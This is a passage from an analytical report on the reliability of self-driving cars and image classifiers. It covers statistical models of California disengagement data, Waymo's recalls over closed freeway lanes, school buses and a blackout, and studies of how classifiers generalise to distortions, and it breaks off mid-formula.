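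The model gives each car an intensity, the number of disengagements to expect per day at a given moment. For car i on day t it is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t)·xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is a baseline that all of a company's cars share. A car that drives twice as far on a given day therefore has twice the expected number of disengagements. The baseline is the company's rate per thousand miles, and it should fall over time if the technology improves. Since companies reported miles only by month, Hong and colleagues spread each car's monthly total evenly over the days.

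For the baseline, they tried three curves that engineers use for conventional software (Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and a spline, a flexible curve that can bend several times. Under Musa-Okumoto, the failure rate eventually falls as one over time, and a car driven steadily keeps accumulating failures as the logarithm of time, much as Brady and colleagues argued for large programs. Under Gompertz and Weibull, the cumulative number of failures levels off at a ceiling.

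Hong and colleagues compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. For Waymo, Musa-Okumoto scored 2769.8 and Gompertz 2769.7, so two years of data from the most experienced company could not show whether the total number of failures would level off or keep growing without limit. Gompertz did better for Cruise, by about four points. Even a decisive result would have been hard to interpret because the baseline is measured in calendar days. It tracks improvement per month of development, during which engineers also run simulations and test elsewhere, rather than per mile driven.

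Three of the four companies improved, according to the best-fitting standard curves. Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.05, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to about 0.05. Pony AI's fell from about 10 to 0.1, but the starting estimate behind this hundredfold improvement is weak because all the disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6 throughout.

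Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others. They multiplied each car's intensity by a random factor with a mean of one and estimated how much the factor varied. It hardly varied at any company, as one would expect of cars running the same software, but the test was weak because the average car disengaged only once in the two years.

### Allowing for bursts

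In September 2026, the statisticians Pan, Hong and Xie reanalyzed the same 479 disengagements in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They used a simpler model, with one count per company per month and a disengagement rate per mile that changes by a constant percentage each month. They then checked how far the monthly counts scattered around that trend.

Their measure of scatter is the dispersion statistic, φ. For each month, they square the difference between the actual and expected number of disengagements and divide by the expected number. They then add up the results and divide by the number of months minus two, because the trend has two parameters. If disengagements occur independently, the variance of a count equals its mean, and φ is near 1. A value well above 1 is called overdispersion. If disengagements always came in pairs, φ would be about 2, and if they came in threes, about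 3.

The table gives their estimates. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors, after allowing for overdispersion.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
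| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

With 24 monthly counts, chance alone would typically move φ by about 0.3 in either direction. The values for Cruise and Zoox are therefore consistent with independent events, but Waymo's is not. Pony AI's value is the highest but also the least reliable, because a single disengagement can add a great deal to φ in a month when the fleet drives so little that the model's expected count is close to zero.

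Bursts carry less information than separate events, so Waymo's 224 disengagements provide only about as much information as 110 independent ones. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied each standard error by the square root of φ. Waymo's estimated monthly change is −0.021 on the usual scale for such models. If its disengagements were independent, the standard error would be 0.011, and the estimate would be nearly two standard errors below zero, which many analysts would take as borderline evidence of improvement. With φ at 2.03, the standard error rises to 0.016, putting the estimate only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should "keep monitoring rather than … report progress".

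Waymo may still have improved. A decline of 2.1% a month would cut its disengagement rate by about 40% in two years, a useful gain, but the data are also compatible with a 72% cut and with a 28% increase. Cruise's improvement is much clearer. Its rate fell by 7% a month, or about 82% in two years, and at that pace it would gain a nine of reliability every 32 months. In 2020 Cruise went 2.3 times as far between disengagements as in 2019, almost exactly in line with the earlier trend.

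The same correction applies to the rise in Nuro's disengagement rate between 2024 and 2025. If the disengagements were independent, the difference would be almost ten standard errors. With φ at 3, as high as Pony AI's, it would still be more than five, so Nuro's rate really did rise, whatever the reason.

### What a burst could mean

A common cause could explain Waymo's extra scatter. For example, a faulty software release could make a whole fleet mishandle several situations until engineers corrected it. But the counts would scatter in the same way if Waymo moved cars from quiet suburbs to a city centre for a month, added a batch of new vehicles, or told test drivers to be more cautious. Differences between cars could also contribute if the more troublesome ones drove more in some months than in others, though Hong and colleagues' test makes that less likely. Pan and colleagues note that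 their correction enlarges the standard errors but doesn't explain why the counts vary.

Some of the scatter may come from changes in the underlying rate rather than from bursts. φ measures departures from a trend that changes by a constant percentage each month, so a rate that fell quickly and then levelled off would raise φ even if every disengagement were independent. The earlier study gives some support for this, since its flexible curve beat the best standard curve by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, the two companies with high φ, but made little difference for Cruise and Zoox. The rate at Waymo and Pony AI therefore probably rose and fell over weeks or months in ways that a smooth curve misses, though the data do not show why.

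A low φ is even less informative about shared causes. Suppose every Cruise disengagement came from one defect, such as misjudging whether a stopped vehicle was parked or waiting. If the cars met such vehicles at a steady rate, the disengagements would be spread evenly over the months and φ would be close to 1, even though a single repair could remove all of them. Monthly counts can reveal clustering in time but contain almost no evidence about clustering across inputs.

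The companies' written descriptions of causes might contain more information. According to Hong and colleagues, Lv and others found that software problems and limitations were the most common causes in the reports for 2014 and 2015. Favarò and others (2018) analysed the causes reported up to 2017 and related disengagements per mile to cumulative miles. Banerjee and others (2018) used regressions to estimate the same relationship in data from 2016 and 2017. Cumulative mileage is a better measure than calendar time for studying the effect of additional driving. But "software" is too broad a label to show whether two disengagements share a defect. An analyst would need to know whether the disengagements in a bad month happened in similar situations, and whether they stopped together after one repair.

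Researchers can see causes more directly in a simulator. Pan and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which engineers injected errors into a simulated car's two-dimensional object detection, three-dimensional object detection and localisation (its estimate of its own position). A model that gave each part a basic error rate, plus an additional rate triggered by errors in the other parts, fitted better than models that treated the parts as independent. At least in that system, one fault could produce several errors in sequence, and on a real road a driver might record the whole sequence as a single disengagement.

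### Koopman's heavy tail

The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that fixing failures as they appear may never make self-driving cars safe enough, because a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by this "drive/fail/fix" process (*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman, 2018). In a talk to a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he illustrated the point with two imaginary fleets, each of which meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drives a billion miles of tests.

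The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. It encounters each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. It also encounters about a thousand surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so fixing every one lowers the failure rate by only 1% and raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Both fleets start with the same failure rate, and the outcomes differ only because the second fleet's failures are spread across more kinds of surprise.

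Koopman chose these numbers for illustration, and a slide about the real distribution has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example also assumes that repairing one kind of surprise never fixes another. If a thousand repairs each fixed a hundred related kinds of surprise, they could remove most of the 100,000. Koopman acknowledged in 2018 that inferring whole classes of unusual situations from road data "will help", which is close to the approach Chang and colleagues later recommended. His argument therefore applies most strongly to a company that repairs one symptom at a time.

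Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, added that surprises may occur together. A blizzard, a clock change or Halloween costumes can affect many cars at once, before engineers can prepare a fix. Such events would raise φ, but a monthly count could not distinguish a costume problem on Halloween night from an unusually bad fortnight. They also argue that because any repair may do harm, a company that relies on test miles alone would have to restart its mileage count after every significant change.

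The California data are evidence against the idea that finding failures by driving and then fixing them achieves little, at least at the failure rates the data cover. Cruise's disengagement rate fell by four-fifths in two years. Zoox showed no improvement in 2018 and 2019, but it drove 37 times as far between disengagements in 2025 as in 2020. Under a power-law tail in which each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes 100 times as much driving, a 37-fold improvement would have required about 1,400 times as much. Zoox had logged roughly 200,000 miles in California from December 2017 to the end of the 2020 reporting year, so it would have needed more than 250 million. All companies together drove about 9 million test miles in the state in 2025. Unless Zoox's tests became much easier or its drivers became much slower to disengage, either the tail was less severe than this or its engineers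 were fixing many failures at a time.

Koopman's main concern, however, is failures thousands of times rarer than a typical disengagement. His talk used the example of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, a rate that would take about a billion miles of testing to confirm. At that rate, the four fleets Hong and colleagues studied would have had about a 4% chance of at least one such mishap in their 4.3 million miles. A company could fix nearly all the problems that cause a disengagement every few thousand miles and still learn almost nothing about how many rarer dangers remain.

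More recently, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman added the separate objection that retraining on a rare case may fail to fix even that case. He speculates that this happens because many companies now train their systems end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions, which makes it hard for engineers to find the training data that will correct one faulty behavior. He also argues that by hiring remote assistants to advise cars in situations they can't handle, the industry has in effect admitted that it cannot train for every rare case. The disengagement reports cannot be used to test his claim about retraining, because companies did not have to say what they had repaired or when.

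### The rules that replaced the reports

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules that replace disengagement reporting, with some provisions taking effect later. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new measures, along with more detailed collision reports and miles travelled. The department agreed with companies that disengagements included too many voluntary and routine exits, and its statement of reasons says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

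The main replacement is called a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction in the car that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis, including cases where the system's performance is only degraded. During testing, a company must report one only if the test driver takes over in response. The new measure should therefore include fewer precautionary takeovers, but it depends heavily on what a company considers a malfunction. For example, a learned system can misread a road sign while every component works as designed. If the driver takes over, the company might reasonably decide that nothing malfunctioned and not report the error, even though it is the kind of failure that patching is supposed to remove.

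Identifying hard braking requires less judgement. Under the definition the DMV proposed in February, a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A car's sensors can record these events without anyone deciding whether safety required the braking. Braking may be the right response to another driver's mistake, though, so the counts will partly depend on the surrounding traffic.

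The new rules also cover commercial service, which the disengagement reports left out. The February proposal covered system failures, miles travelled and immobilisations in deployment as well as in testing. With these data, analysts could calculate failure rates for fleets that carry paying passengers and see whether cars tend to get stuck on the same days. If companies report exact times and places, a burst of immobilisations during a power cut would be much clearer evidence of a shared trigger than a month with many disengagements.

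An earlier draft would also have required companies seeking changes to a driverless testing permit to describe what contributed to each hard-braking event and what they had done to remedy the cause. The DMV dropped this requirement because collecting the descriptions would have taken too much manual work, though it can still ask about particular incidents. Without these descriptions, if immobilisations fall after a software update, outsiders will often be unable to tell which failures the engineers were trying to fix or whether the update also reduced others.

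## Waymo's driverless fleet and its repeated recalls

Federal recall filings contain some of the information missing from California's disengagement reports. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must tell the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), what goes wrong, how the company learned of it and what it has changed. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns every car in its fleet and can send new software to all of them, so its recalls seldom require taking cars to a workshop. It has sometimes finished the repair before filing the recall.

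The dates in the filings allow a rough test for common causes. A failure with its own cause should stop once engineers repair it properly. If similar failures return, the engineers may have fixed only the trigger they saw and left the underlying weakness in place. But they may also have botched the repair or introduced a new fault in a later release, and two unrelated faults can look the same to an outside observer. A recurrence is therefore a reason to look for a common cause, but the details of the later failures are better evidence than the recurrence itself.

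### Closed freeway lanes

According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reported that the company eventually allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

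NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first failures. On April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone. On April 19, five more cars did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures and response to them.

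On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking freeway lanes as closed and entered active construction zones. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars.

The June repair was broader than the April one. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction and to let remote staff help any car that entered a zone anyway. It installed the software between June 16 and June 29 and began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

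Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The second filing, recall 26E086, covers 4,488 cars and lists eight events between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

| 2026 | Cars | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | Passed a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix | |
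| April 19 | 5 | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving and improved awareness of closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, then recalled and updated the software |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed a second recall |

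The November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). By November 9, three cars had entered closed lanes despite the update. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It filed the second recall on November 19 and was still working on a remedy the next day, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

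California's Department of Motor Vehicles told the press that three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but Waymo's filing lists a group of three on November 9. These may be the same cars with one date wrong, or the Burlingame cars may be among the filing's first eight. The total is 11 in either case.

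### Did the June repair miss a common cause?

The April measures were unlikely to prevent what happened in May. The Phoenix cars had missed signs at the entrance to closures planned in advance, which a better list of closures would help with. The Bay Area cars drove between cones, possibly to avoid something else. The filing is consistent with two explanations. A weakness in interpreting freeway construction may have caused both problems, in which case Waymo addressed one effect in April and encountered another a month later. Alternatively, the two causes in the filing may be separate faults, in which case one may have affected the Phoenix cars and the other some of the Bay Area cars.

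In June Waymo tried to fix both causes, the kind of broad repair that Chang and colleagues recommend, so the autumn failures are more informative. The second filing, as Wilkins quotes it, describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Poor recognition was one of the faults that the June software was supposed to correct, which is fairly strong evidence that at least one cause remained after the repair.

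This is not proof, because the two recalls cover different cars. The June recall applied only to Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the autumn events involved the fifth and sixth generations. A closed lane may also lack the signs, machines and workers that the updated software used to recognise a construction zone. Waymo's engineers could settle this by replaying the April and May encounters in simulation with the October software. If the software handled those encounters but still failed on the October closures, the repair had fixed the cases it was based on without generalising to new ones.

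An incident on November 6 shows how a narrow repair can leave a related failure unfixed. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and according to Rivers it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The June software had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

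California's regulators stressed that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed May 18, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. They will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

### Thirteen events on three days

The spring failures were also heavily bunched. From April 11 to May 18 is 38 days, counting both ends, and 13 events in 38 days is an average of 0.34 a day. If independent events occur at an average rate of m per day, the chance of exactly k on a given day is

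P(k) = m^k·exp(−m)/k!

With m = 0.34, the chance of seven or more events on a given day is about 8 in 100 million. The chance of this happening on any of the 38 days is about 38 times as high, or one in 330,000, which is still far too small for coincidence. Thirteen independent events would typically have fallen on about 11 different days, but these fell on three.

Uneven exposure weakens the calculation. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period, and on many nights its cars may not have encountered any closures. If all the exposure fell on just ten of the 38 days, the average on those days would be 1.3 events. The chance of seven or more events on a given one of those days would then be about 4 in 10,000, and the chance of this happening on any of the ten would be about one in 250. That is a little over a thousand times higher than in the earlier calculation, but chance is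 still an unlikely explanation for the bunching.

The count is also incomplete. The committee acted in May after considering "these and other events", so the 13 in the filing are the ones Waymo chose to describe. A company is more likely to describe a night when seven cars failed than a night when one did, which would make the failures look more clustered than they were.

The dispersion statistic φ that Pan and colleagues used for disengagements is about 5.6 for these 38 daily counts, compared with 2 for Waymo's monthly disengagements in 2018 and 2019. Dividing 13 by 5.6 shows that the 13 failures carry about as much information as two or three independent events, which roughly matches the three bad days. Because all the cars run nearly the same software, a single road crew can cause seven failures in a night. The filing attributes the seven cars' failures to the same defect but does not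 state that they happened at one site.

This is clustering across copies and in time. It doesn't by itself show clustering across inputs, which is the kind that determines how much a repair helps. Seven cars failing at one set of cones could all have encountered a single failure mode. There is better evidence of clustering across inputs in the fact that the same class of failure appeared in two cities, by two routes, and again after a repair aimed at the whole class.

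The bunching also makes it hard to say whether the June repair reduced the failure rate. Waymo's earlier filing lists 13 events in the roughly six months between the start of public freeway rides and May 18, or about two a month. Its later filing lists 11 in the four and a half months between June 25 and November 9, a slightly higher monthly rate. Waymo's freeway mileage probably grew over the year, so the rate per mile may have fallen. But there were so few separate bursts before and after the repair that the underlying rate could have halved or doubled without a clear change in these counts.

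### School buses

American traffic law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and to stay stopped until the children are clear. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car failed to do this in Atlanta on September 22, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 more cases. Tanya Topka, director of the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask whether Waymo had stopped operating at the times the district requested, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall.

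Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars on December 10. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its arm. The cars had usually detected the bus. The filing also mentions features designed to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. These features may have contributed to the defect. If so, it resembled the freeway defect in May, when one sensible aim overrode another.

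*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the affected software ran from the August 20, 2025, release to the November 5 release, which suggests that an ordinary update introduced the defect. In a car whose behaviour depends on large trained networks, a change meant to affect how it responds to ambulances could also alter how it responds to school buses, and nobody would find out until the car encountered one.

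Waymo had updated the whole fleet by November 17. Austin officials counted at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars, a formal review of whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete.

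The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was on the road for about 13 weeks. The period between the end of the repair and the query was almost a year, with nearly three times as many school weeks. At an unchanged rate, about three-quarters of the incidents would have fallen in the later period. If only a bare majority did, the rate per school week would have dropped by more than 60%. NHTSA has not published the total, and it may have stopped counting well before November. Closer attention from schools after the first reports would also have raised the later count. The later incidents do show that the November 2025 update left a good deal unrepaired.

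At least one of the violations had a different cause. Federal investigators found that human error contributed to an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car had sent a question about the bus to one of Waymo's remote assistants, who gave a wrong answer. A bus camera would have recorded the same violation as in the autumn, but retraining on school buses would not have prevented it unless the car became confident enough to decide without the assistant. A count of violations before and after a software update therefore mixes failures that the update could have fixed with failures that it could not.

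Later changes may have worked better. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). April to early November includes about 20 school weeks. Austin alone documented more than one violation a week in the autumn of 2025, so 20 weeks without a violation would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But a violation only leads to a citation if someone issues one. Waymo may also have kept its cars away from buses at the busiest times, which would reduce violations without improving the driving.

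The other recall that Waymo filed on November 19, 2026, concerns a similar failure. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car was in a collision. Rivers, describing the filing, gives the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6.

In both cases, a car was signaled to wait, once by a school bus and once by an officer, and moved off while the signal still applied. Both failures might have the same cause, such as software that gives a temporary instruction too little weight once the car has obeyed it. If so, the 2025 school-bus repair treated only one symptom. But the resemblance could be superficial, because losing sight of an officer is a problem of memory and perception, while the bus may have been in full view with its lights still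 flashing. Waymo could test for a shared cause by running the software from before and after the school-bus repair on recorded encounters with traffic officers, which were not used in that repair.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. The driving software handled most of the dark signals, and Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, treating each as a four-way stop. But in uncertain cases, a car would sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go. During the blackout, cars sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for answers.

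This could happen even if each car behaved reasonably. Asking for confirmation at an unfamiliar intersection is cautious, and a wait of a few seconds does little harm. Waymo says the arrangement had worked in smaller power cuts. The trouble arose because all the cars relied on the same limited capacity to answer their requests, and one event made them all need it at once.

Remote assistance can become overloaded abruptly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute, so the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour, and the staff answer almost at once. In a blackout, each car asks after every 20 minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 3,000 requests an hour. The staff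 can't keep up with that rate, so a queue of waiting cars builds up.

The queue stops growing only because a waiting car sends no new requests. At three requests an hour per moving car, 1,200 answers an hour can keep 400 cars moving. The other 600 wait half an hour each for an answer. If the cars sent requests half as often, 200 would be waiting, for about ten minutes each. If they sent one an hour, there would be only 1,000 requests an hour and the long queue would disappear, so small changes in how readily a car requests help can determine whether the fleet moves.

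Tests on individual cars would miss this failure. An engineer could send one car through 7,000 dark intersections, find that it handled nearly all of them well with an occasional brief question, and approve it. The failure appears only when the test accounts for how many cars are asking questions and how many staff are available to answer. Better driving would not necessarily prevent it, because a car can judge every intersection correctly and still ask too often.

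Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer requests to remote staff. This addresses the cause of the jam fairly directly, but only another large blackout would test it on the road. Meanwhile, Waymo came to depend on remote staff in other situations. The June freeway repair included more remote help for cars that had entered a construction zone, and the January error in Austin also came through remote help. If a storm or an earthquake closed many roads at once, these requests would compete with all the others for the staff's attention.

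### Repairs that seem to have held

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions in Phoenix with the same pickup truck. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and a Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car did the same. This is an unusually clear case of failures clustering across copies of the same system. Waymo issued another recall in June 2024 after an empty car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley because its software had underestimated the damage a pole could do.

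The best comparison with the freeway case is the May 2025 recall, which followed low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars running software released before November 7, 2024. Waymo had therefore repaired the fault six months before it filed the recall, and the updated cars had been driving since. NHTSA closed its investigation of the collisions in July 2025. Waymo's later recalls for school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals do not concern gates, poles or towed trucks.

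A period without a repeat failure is stronger evidence that a repair worked if the failure used to happen often. If a repair had no effect on a failure with rate λ, the chance of not seeing it again over a distance E would be exp(−λ·E). Waymo had driven very roughly 10 million miles without a human driver when its cars hit the towed truck, and it had driven some 260 million more by June 2026. One incident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even if the true rate had been one per 50 million miles, about five more incidents would have been expected by then if the repair had done nothing, and the chance of seeing none would have been below 1%.

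A lack of further reports is also better evidence that these failures stopped than that the freeway incursions did. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, so another series of collisions with gates would probably have come to light. A car that drives through a closed lane without crashing leaves no such record unless someone films it or Waymo looks for it.

The repairs that held may have addressed easier problems. A car that detects a gate or a pole and classifies it as solid has most of the information it needs. A row of cones, a stop arm or an officer's raised hand temporarily changes what the car is allowed to do on a road that otherwise looks open. If Waymo's software is generally weak on such temporary instructions, we would expect repairs to fix single instances while new ones keep appearing, which is what the filings record. This explanation is a conjecture based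 on a handful of recalls.

The labels also bias the comparison. "Closed freeway lanes" covers far more scenes than "pickup towed at an angle", and a broader category will see a recurrence sooner even if its failures are unrelated. If Waymo had recorded the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents as two defects, one about ramp signs and one about cones, the April repair might have counted as a success.

Restricting where cars drive can also look like a successful repair. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) traces the recall to an empty car that encountered an impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, and to operational changes Waymo made the same day. The interim remedy, like the freeway pause in November, was mainly to keep cars out of the situation. This is a sensible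 way to protect the public, but a car that never encounters a flood provides no evidence about whether it can recognise one, and the failures may return when the restriction ends.

### Fewer crashes, and clusters that recur

Waymo's overall crash record is very good. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the comparison depends on an estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same streets. Still, only a very large error could erase an 82% difference.

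The recalls are compatible with the crash record because a failure can warrant a recall without causing an injury. None of the 24 listed freeway incursions involved a collision, so none counts as an injury crash. Neither does passing a school bus when no child is crossing, or blocking an intersection in a blackout. Such failures can lead to injuries but mostly have not.

Even a cluster that did cause injuries would barely change the average. Suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. If all 13 of the spring incursions had injured someone, Waymo's total would have been about 207, and it could still have reported 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Because 13 more injury crashes would change the figure by only about one percentage point, it can't be used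 to judge whether a particular repair worked.

The average also mostly reflects the kind of driving Waymo does most. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025 and never reached most of its operating areas, so freeway miles are probably a small part of the 270 million. The total also spans several years of software releases, so a defect introduced in one release and removed in another, as the school-bus defect seems to have been in part, affects only the miles driven in between.

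The average crash rate is more useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo car and an ordinary taxi on a city street, but someone repairing a freeway at night has more reason to care about clusters of failures. When one car misreads the cones, others with the same software may follow it into the closed lane within minutes, whereas a human driver usually makes that mistake alone. The crash record cannot yet show how often such a cluster would kill someone. American drivers kill someone roughly once per 100 million miles, so Waymo's 270 million miles are enough to measure its injury rate well but too few to measure its death rate with much precision.

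## Image classifiers: corrupted photographs, shortcuts and adversarial perturbations

Outsiders cannot replay Waymo's spring encounters with its autumn software, but anyone with a few graphics processors can run an equivalent test on an image classifier. This is a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers train the network to avoid one kind of failure, then measure how it does on kinds left out of the training. They have done this with pictures spoiled by noise, objects in unusual surroundings, and pictures that an attacker has deliberately altered.

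### Training on one kind of noise

Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel. Both look like grain to a person, and the object is usually still easy to recognise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained a standard network on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise and tested it on pictures with uniform noise. Its accuracy was close to the 6% expected from guessing among 16 categories.

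Geirhos and colleagues tested people in a laboratory, over 82,880 trials, and found that networks trained on clean pictures did worse than people on most kinds of distortion. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, but on other distortions the training helped slightly in a few cases and did harm in others.

They then trained one network on eight kinds of picture at once, leaving out one kind of noise. The network reached high accuracy on all eight kinds but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise it had not seen, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Training on the eight kinds had closed only about a tenth of the gap between guessing and the accuracy of the network trained on that noise.

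The noises that Geirhos and colleagues left out of training were among the hardest distortions in the study, so training may carry over better between milder ones. They concluded that developers cannot train on every distortion because there are unlimited possible distortions. This argument, like the one from a billion combinations of car parts, needs an assumption about how often each case occurs. A camera on a car meets rain, glare and dirt far more often than most of the distortions a researcher could invent, so a developer who trained on a few dozen common ones might remove most of the failures.

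### Accuracy on unfamiliar photographs

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when developers do not target any particular distortion. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on ordinary pictures and on pictures that differed in some way from its training data. They then plotted each model's two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches the region near 100%. For many kinds of difference, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

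The table gives R² for several of these comparisons. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training pictures | Unfamiliar test pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | New pictures collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
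| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, in the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

A model's accuracy on ordinary images was enough to predict how well it would do in fog or on later satellite images, but not how well it would do on noisy ones. Changing the network's design, the length of training or the amount of training data changed both accuracies together but rarely changed the relationship between them. Models with the same ordinary accuracy did not differ much in fog, as they could have if failures in fog had a separate cause. A developer who improves a classifier on ordinary images can therefore expect it to improve on foggy ones too, without collecting any foggy images. This is a strong reason to prefer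 general improvement to targeted fixes.

The line also shows how much of the improvement carries over. Miller and colleagues derived it for an idealised classifier as

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

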